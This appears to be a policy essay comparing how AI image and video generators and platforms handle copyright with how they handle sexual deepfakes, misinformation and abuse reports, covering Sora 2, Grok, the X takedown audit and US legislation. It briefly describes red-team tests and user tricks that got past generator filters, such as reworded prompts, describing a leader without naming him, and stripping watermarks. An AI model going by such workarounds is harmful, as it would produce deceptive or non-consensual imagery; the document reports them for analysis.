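| | Section 512 (1998) | Take It Down Act (2025) | NO FAKES bill as introduced (2026) |
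|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Copyright owner | Person shown | Person shown, or whoever holds the right |
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
| Other copies | No general duty | Known identical copies | Later uploads with the same fingerprint, on sites for user uploads |
| Appeal by the person who posted it | Yes | No | Yes, with a notarised signature |
| Knowingly false complaint | Damages | No specific penalty | $25,000 or more |
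| Site ignores a valid complaint | Can lose protection from damages | FTC penalties | Damages of up to $750,000 per work, or more if the actual loss is greater |

Calling a likeness intellectual property could also expose websites to more lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property law. The bill states that the new right falls within that exception, so a woman could sue a site that ignored her complaint about a fake. Section 230 might otherwise block her claim.

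The bill would put much less pressure on generators. A company whose product can make such fakes would be liable only if it designed the product primarily to imitate specifically identified people without permission, marketed it for that purpose, or offered a product with little other commercial use. The drafters took this test almost word for word from the section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bans tools for breaking copy protection. A general image generator would easily avoid liability. An app that undresses whoever appears in an uploaded photo might avoid it too, because its maker didn't design it to imitate anyone in particular.

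The bill has broad support among performers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA published a letter in favour of it with more than 16,000 signatures, and YouTube and TikTok also back it. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content and that its counter-notification system is unworkable. The possible damages make the first objection plausible, but the bill does penalise false complaints and exempt parody, news and documentaries. Those exemptions would not apply to sexually explicit fakes under the text introduced in May.

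### Sora after Cranston and King

In October 2025, shortly after tightening Sora 2's rules on characters, OpenAI made changes in response to complaints about the likenesses of the actor Bryan Cranston and the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. Despite the close timing, the order of events suggests that these changes were not a copyright measure extended to people.

When Sora 2 launched, its opt-in rule for living people was stricter than its opt-out rule for copyrighted characters. People consented by recording themselves through the cameo feature, and OpenAI also restricted uploads of images showing realistic people. Altman later promised to tighten the copyright rule for characters, citing the likeness rule for people as the model.

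Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA after users generated his face and voice without his consent, which the existing rule should have prevented. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and representatives of the big talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who had not opted in, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. Digital Watch's *New copyright settings announced for Sora 2 video generation* also notes that Cranston thanked the company.

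OpenAI had allowed videos of historical figures, and users made disrespectful ones of King. On 16 October, after his estate complained, OpenAI paused all videos of him. It also announced that representatives of other dead public figures could ask it to stop the use of those figures' likenesses. This was an opt-out rule, the kind OpenAI had just promised to replace for characters. It didn't help families who didn't know about it or had nobody to make the request.

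People without talent agents had most of their protection before either complaint, because the launch rules covered everyone. A text prompt can't produce an accurate fake of a private person who isn't in the model's training data, so the restriction on uploads mattered more to a schoolgirl than anything OpenAI promised Cranston. She may also have benefited from his complaint if OpenAI responded by improving a general detector, but not if it mainly added well-known faces and voices to a list. OpenAI did not publish the before-and-after error rates needed to tell which it did.

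Agents and estates gave their clients a way to get OpenAI's attention. A private person could use the app's reporting function, but a single report is unlikely to lead to a joint statement with the company.

### What carries over and what has to be built separately

A fingerprint system built for copyright can be used against other harms almost unchanged, because the comparison is the same whatever is on the list. The list itself is harder to obtain. Studios are happy to supply their films, but only a few authorised organisations can lawfully keep collections of child abuse images, and victims of intimate-image abuse may not want anyone else to see the pictures.

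Complaint channels also transfer well to other harms. To handle letters from Disney, a company needs a form, a queue, a way to check who is complaining and somebody with the authority to block a prompt. It needs the same things to handle a woman's report of a fake image or video. But her complaint is more urgent, and staff need different training because the case may involve blackmail or a child.

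Logs are also useful against both copyright infringement and other harms. Midjourney's record of prompts and pictures could help Disney prove how often the service drew Buzz Lightyear, and a similar record could help police find out who made a sexual fake. The invisible watermark that CapCut added to Seedance's videos could help trace both infringing videos and sexual fakes. But logging also means that the company keeps a detailed history of what its innocent customers asked for.

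Copyright's appeal process is harder to reuse for intimate pictures. Under section 512, a site normally restores disputed material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. A studio may lose some money if an infringing clip is restored, but restoring an intimate picture during the dispute could do damage that no later ruling can undo. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the picture down until somebody decides the appeal. It is a weaker argument for having no appeal at all, as under the Take It Down Act.

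Copyright filters are little help in judging consent, age or deception. A character detector compares a picture with a known design, such as Elsa's, and the result doesn't depend on who requested the picture. Two nude pictures of the same woman can be nearly identical even though she agreed to only one of them. Age is partly visible, but the system has to estimate a stranger's age without a reference picture. Whether a video of a politician deceives anyone depends on the caption, the audience and the politician's real views.

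Recognising a particular face is closer to recognising a character, so part of that technology could be useful against sexual fakes. But the system needs a reference picture of each person it protects. Pictures of Cranston are easy to find online, while a private person would have to give an AI company a scan of her face and trust it to keep the scan safe. A developer can avoid the need for reference pictures by refusing every upload that shows a realistic person, as CapCut did with Seedance 2.0. That protects people who have never heard of the service, but it also stops a parent from putting their son in a birthday video.

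## Whether copyright crowds out attention to other harms

Copyright could crowd out attention to other harms by taking up engineers' time, by putting rights holders' complaints ahead of others, or by occupying lawmakers and journalists. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| What copyright might displace | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering effort | Safety filters get worse, or arrive late, once a company starts copyright work | Both kinds of filter improve together |
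| Complaint handling | Abuse reports wait longer when copyright notices increase | Abuse reports speed up without slowing copyright notices |
| Public and legal attention | Bills or investigations on other harms stall because copyright takes their place | Lawmakers and regulators act on other harms during copyright disputes |

Better treatment for copyright complaints doesn't prove that copyright crowds out attention to other harms. If a company answers Disney in a day and a schoolgirl in a month, it may be neglecting her because of Disney, or it might have neglected her anyway.

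### The takedown audit of X

The best evidence on complaints comes from a University of Michigan experiment on X. The site removed every nude picture reported as copyright infringement, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated five nude pictures of invented women, then used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures. The researchers reported the 25 posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the 25 from the other five as non-consensual nudity, so both groups contained the same pictures.

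The complaints were similar too. One began "I own the copyright to this photo" and the other "This is a photo of me", and both asked X to remove the picture immediately. The copyright complaint also contained legal wording, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short version.

On average, X took about 20 hours to remove a picture in the copyright group. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted those pictures, but took no action against the other five.

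The sample is smaller than it looks. X removed all the reported copies of a picture within minutes of each other, which suggests it made about five decisions, not 25. But the result is still hard to explain as luck. If five out of ten decisions led to removal and the type of complaint made no difference, all five removals would follow the same type of complaint only about once in 126 times.

Part of the gap may exist because nudity reports are harder to judge. X allows consensual adult nudity, so a moderator who receives a nudity report has to decide whether the woman consented. The copyright form asks for a link to the original picture, which is much easier to check. This difference could explain some delays or mistakes, but it probably doesn't explain why three weeks passed without any removals.

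The audit shows that X gave copyright notices priority, but not that those notices slowed the nudity reports, because the researchers didn't vary the number of copyright notices. X received more than 150,000 copyright notices in 2021, so it could evidently process complaints in bulk when it had a legal reason to.

Copyright notices about intimate images work much less well with the websites that host them than with Google. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 54,000 copyright reports about such images, covering over 85 million web addresses. For non-commercial requests, such as those from victims of "revenge porn", Google removed more than half of the addresses from its search results within 48 hours. The websites took more than 45 days to remove the typical picture, and removed only 5.39% within 48 hours. The sites that victims reported most often were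 small. Rights holders therefore don't get priority everywhere, since a small site that ignores all notices treats them no better than victims.

### What has changed since the audit

The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. The FTC's chairman sent X and other companies a letter about the deadline, according to FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the audit's lead author, Qiwei Li: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Li also warns that fast removals may take down other material by mistake.

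The Act leaves most of the work to victims, who still have to find, document and report the pictures, then start again when the pictures reappear on another site. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 victims, found platforms' reporting processes "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". A 2026 white paper from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab still describes reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

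Legal pressure also depends on the target having something to lose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums around the time in 2025 when Congress passed the Act and the deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down. They compared sections for sexual deepfakes with sections for other pornography, and found that people shared and requested more deepfakes afterwards. The platforms' removal duties had not yet begun, so the study provides little evidence about the 48-hour rule. MrDeepfakes users may also have moved to these forums.

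### People who use copyright because it works

Victims often turn to copyright because the alternatives are worse. In *Weaponizing Copyright*, Smith describes a woman, called Hilary in the article, whose former partner posted the nude selfies she had sent him. She applied to register more than 100 of them with the Copyright Office and then sent takedown notices to the sites. She wanted only to get the pictures off the internet and had no interest in selling them.

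Smith gives several reasons why copyright suits this purpose. Copyright exists as soon as somebody takes a photo. A notice can get a picture removed without a judge. Courts rarely examine copyright claims separately for their effect on free speech, because they assume that fair use and the freedom to copy ideas already protect it. And Section 230 doesn't protect websites from intellectual property claims.

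Victims who send X a copyright complaint may reveal their name and address to their abuser, because X passes these details on to the person who posted the picture. Abusers can use copyright as well. Smith reports that a lawyer sued his former partner for copyright infringement to stop her from publishing the abusive messages he had sent her.

In *Copyright's Memory Hole*, Goldman and Silbey (2020) object to using copyright as a general law of privacy and reputation. They argue that copyright gives authors exclusive rights in order to increase public knowledge, so using it to bury embarrassing facts defeats its purpose. They call the resulting gaps in what society knows "memory holes," after the chutes that destroy old records in George Orwell's *1984*.

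They accept a few exceptions, such as works that a living author has never shared. Hilary's case nearly fits that exception, but she had sent the pictures to one person. According to Santa Clara Law, where Goldman teaches, their proposed reforms include stronger fair use, legal fees for more defendants who win, and a shorter period of protection when the owner's real concern is privacy. These reforms would make it harder for the abusive lawyer to silence his former partner. Before the Take It Down Act, they might also have weakened one of the few tools Hilary had.

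In an early version of *A Law of One's Own*, Li and colleagues argue that lawmakers and technologists failed to develop better processes for nonconsensual intimate images partly because copyright worked to some extent. The dates are consistent with this explanation, since 27 years passed between section 512 and the Take It Down Act. By 2024, 48 states had laws against sharing such images, but these laws mostly punished the person who posted the images and did little to get them removed.

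Section 230 is a simpler explanation for the delay, because it removed most of the legal pressure on websites and was hard to change. Copyright law also gave Congress a procedure to copy, without which the Take It Down Act might have passed even later.

Recent events give little support to the idea that copyright uses up lawmakers' attention. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, while two measures that rights holders wanted, the NO FAKES and CREATOR bills, had not become law by the autumn of 2026. Another bill for victims of sexual deepfakes had passed the Senate but had no House vote scheduled as of late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026). The site is openly partisan and blames Republican leaders, not copyright, for the delay.

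### How quickly OpenAI acted on Sora 2

Sora 2 seems to allow a direct comparison, because users caused several kinds of problems with it in the same few weeks. The table gives the dates of each problem and of OpenAI's first known change. "Not found" marks a missing date, and OpenAI may have changed a filter without announcing it.

| Problem | Known since | First known change | Days between | Difficulty |
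|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | 30 September 2025 (launch) | Promise on 3 October, refusals by 8 October | 3 to promise, up to 8 to refuse | Fairly easy for famous names and designs |
| Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | Not found | 16 October | Unknown | Easy, because he is one known person |
| Bryan Cranston's face and voice | Not found | Announced 20 October | Unknown | Moderate |
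| Volodymyr Zelensky, described but not named | 10 October | Blocked by 15 October | Up to 5 | Moderate |
| False news clips | 14 October (test) | Not found | Unknown | Hard, because the filter must know what is true |
| Violent videos | By November | Not found | Unknown | Moderate |
| Sexual videos from reworded prompts | By November | Not found | Unknown | Moderate |
| Hateful videos | By November | Not found | Unknown | Hard, because hate often depends on context |

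The last three rows come from RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter that summarises other organisations' findings. Researchers generated videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, users shared prompts that bypassed the limits on sexual content, and a civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos.

Copyright has the clearest record of a quick response, but the table exaggerates the contrast with other harms. OpenAI allowed most characters at launch, so it could stop many videos by changing a rule. It already banned sexual and violent videos, and its filters caught about 95% or more of them in its own tests. Catching the rest takes longer than adding a new block. The copyright change was also easier to notice, because users whose requests were blocked saw a message saying the requests resembled third-party content. If OpenAI also improved its hate filter that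 month, few users would have complained, so the change would have been harder to notice.

The false news clips are the best documented of the other problems. On 14 October, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They left out claims about named officials, because Sora was supposed to refuse those, and reworded each refused prompt up to twice. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. One video showed a Moldovan official destroying ballots, and another showed a toddler in the custody of immigration officers. With only 20 claims tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

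OpenAI replied that it acts when it detects misuse and pointed to its watermarks, but it didn't mention any change that would stop the false claims. NewsGuard removed the visible watermark with a free tool in about four minutes. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard later used 20 Sora videos of false claims to test whether chatbots could recognise fakes. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) is dated January. The October test had produced videos for only 16 claims, so some of the 20 were probably new. This suggests the problem continued after October, though NewsGuard could have made the extra videos soon after its first test.

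The lack of a quick fix for false news doesn't show that copyright work took up engineers' time, because false news is harder to filter. A filter can recognise Pikachu from thousands of existing pictures, but to catch a false news video it would need evidence that, for example, no official in Moldova tore up ballots in September, perhaps only days after the rumour began. OpenAI could instead refuse anything that looked like a news broadcast, but that would also block satire and students' film projects.

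The Zelensky case is weak evidence against the idea that copyright crowds out attention to other harms. On 10 October, Sora refused to depict him by name but drew someone like him when NewsGuard asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same prompt failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. If OpenAI fixed the gap, it did so within days of its big change on copyright, so the copyright work didn't stop it from improving the rule on public figures. But the 10 October result may have been chance, since Sora's responses to the same prompt vary.

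### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's Grok is a useful test because its failure over sexual images was so severe. If copyright work causes such failures, xAI should have been busy protecting Batman while it neglected women and children.

Grok is a chatbot that users can call on in public threads on X. In late December 2025 it gained an image-editing tool, and users soon discovered that they could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her. The result appeared in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks, including some of children. Dupré (2026) recalls in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, xAI, first responded by laughing at the pictures.

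On 9 January 2026, the company limited image generation on X to paying users. Five days later it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own later that month.

The restrictions didn't end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and used an AI model and human reviewers to examine about 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3%, or roughly 1,500, contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. Many users asked for small edits, such as a more revealing outfit, instead of nudity. The true share may be higher, because the researchers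 could no longer open some images, and X may have deleted some of them for breaking its rules.

By July, xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which had helped lead to at least 244 arrests. ETtoday's *xAI首度提告Grok用戶 控AI遭濫用製作兒少性虐待影像* (2026) gives these figures in a report on xAI's first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making sexual images of adults and children. The figures show that xAI was enforcing its rules, but they don't measure how often Grok still produced prohibited content. A rise in reports can mean better detection or more abuse. Because reports to the centre concern children, they also don't measure how well xAI protected adults.

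At the same time, xAI was resisting a stricter law. Masnick reports that it sued in July to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. He condemns such tools, and Grok in particular, but thinks the law is unconstitutionally broad.

Grok's limits on copyright in January 2026 are less clear. When xAI first added image generation in August 2024, users easily made pictures of Mickey Mouse and Nintendo characters, and fake images of politicians. xAI also declined to sign the copyright chapter of the European code of practice. Hoag and colleagues didn't include Grok among their fourteen generators, so their study can't show whether its copyright filter had improved by 2026. The available evidence suggests xAI was relaxed about copyright too, so copyright is an unlikely cause of its failure to protect women.

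The lawsuits suggest a different cause. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that Grok's safeguards were deliberately weaker to attract users. SpaceX has yet to answer the allegations in court, but they resemble Nelson Chu's commercial explanation for weak copyright filters. A company that puts growth ahead of complaints would be lax about both copyrighted characters and sexual fakes.

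### Whether lax companies are lax about everything

If the same companies are lax about both copyright and other harms, the two problems may have a common cause, such as a hurry to release products or a dislike of restrictions. If attention to one reduced attention to the other, companies would tend to be strict about one and lax about the other.

The test results lean towards a common cause for copyright refusals and refusals of other harmful prompts. In OVERT, ChatGPT refused the largest share of harmful prompts both in the copyright category and in the other eight combined, and Stable Diffusion refused the smallest. The correlation across the five systems is about 0.75, but the sample is very small, and much of the correlation comes from Stable Diffusion, which refused almost nothing.

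Midjourney is an exception. It blocked nudity and violence but let users generate characters such as Darth Vader. It probably allowed them because they were popular with its customers and it believed it had a good fair use defence, rather than because blocking nudity took attention away from copyright.

Comparisons between companies can also hide a trade-off inside each one. Suppose a small developer has ten filter engineers, with two on copyright and eight on safety, while a large one has 100, with 30 on copyright and 70 on safety. The large developer does more of both, so copyright and safety work appear to increase together, even though at each company every engineer assigned to copyright leaves one fewer for safety.

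Changes within one company over time are therefore better evidence. When CapCut released Seedance 2.0 outside China, it announced a block on characters and a restriction on real faces at the same time. OpenAI tightened Sora's rules on characters and then its rules on King and Cranston within two weeks. Both companies strengthened several guardrails after the same wave of criticism, which fits a common cause better than a trade-off between copyright and other harms. Still, the complaints about copyright and the complaints from actors both came largely from Hollywood, so neither case shows what happened to people without a studio, an estate or a union behind them.

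### Enforcement follows who can sue

Copyright may get better treatment simply because copyright owners can make it expensive for companies to ignore them. That would explain why X treated identical pictures so differently, even if enforcing copyright takes nothing away from victims.

The ability to sue doesn't fully explain which requests generators refuse. On 14 October 2025, when Sora was already refusing to show Dracula in Paris, it made a hoax video of a Coca-Cola spokesperson for NewsGuard, even though Coca-Cola can afford lawyers. In the sample collected by Fontana and colleagues, celebrities made up 24% of the people whom Grok sexualised and private individuals 23%, so fame and money didn't reliably protect people either. A better version of the explanation would account for how likely a complaint is to succeed, how much it would cost the company, and how much attention it would attract.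 Private individuals have also begun to sue. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that several plaintiffs accuse Grok of creating naked images from photos taken when they were children.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If copyright crowds out other complaints, weakening it should help victims by freeing moderators' time. If companies instead respond to legal risk, weakening copyright would not help victims, but giving them enforceable rights of their own would.

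Two legal changes in 2026 allow a partial test of whether copyright notices crowd out abuse reports. On 25 March, the Supreme Court's Cox decision reduced the risk of contributory liability for copyright infringement, and on 19 May the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule took effect. If copyright notices had been crowding out abuse reports, a platform that relaxed its copyright work after Cox should have handled those reports faster during the eight weeks in between. If response times depended on legal risk instead, they should have improved around 19 May. The test would require each platform's weekly response times for both kinds of complaint, and it would work only if platforms had relaxed their copyright work after Cox. Many may not have, since the decision left other copyright claims intact.

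Some of these figures are partly public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms such as X to publish how many notices they receive about each type of illegal content, how long they typically take to act, and how many moderators they have for each EU language. But a count of French-speaking moderators doesn't show how many of them handle copyright and how many handle sexual abuse.

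Testing the engineering claim would require internal records from the companies that make generators. OpenAI's staffing lists for the first week of October 2025 could show who built or extended Sora's character block and what they had worked on before. Its budget could show whether the money came from safety work, the legal department or the licensing business that OpenAI hoped to build with Disney.
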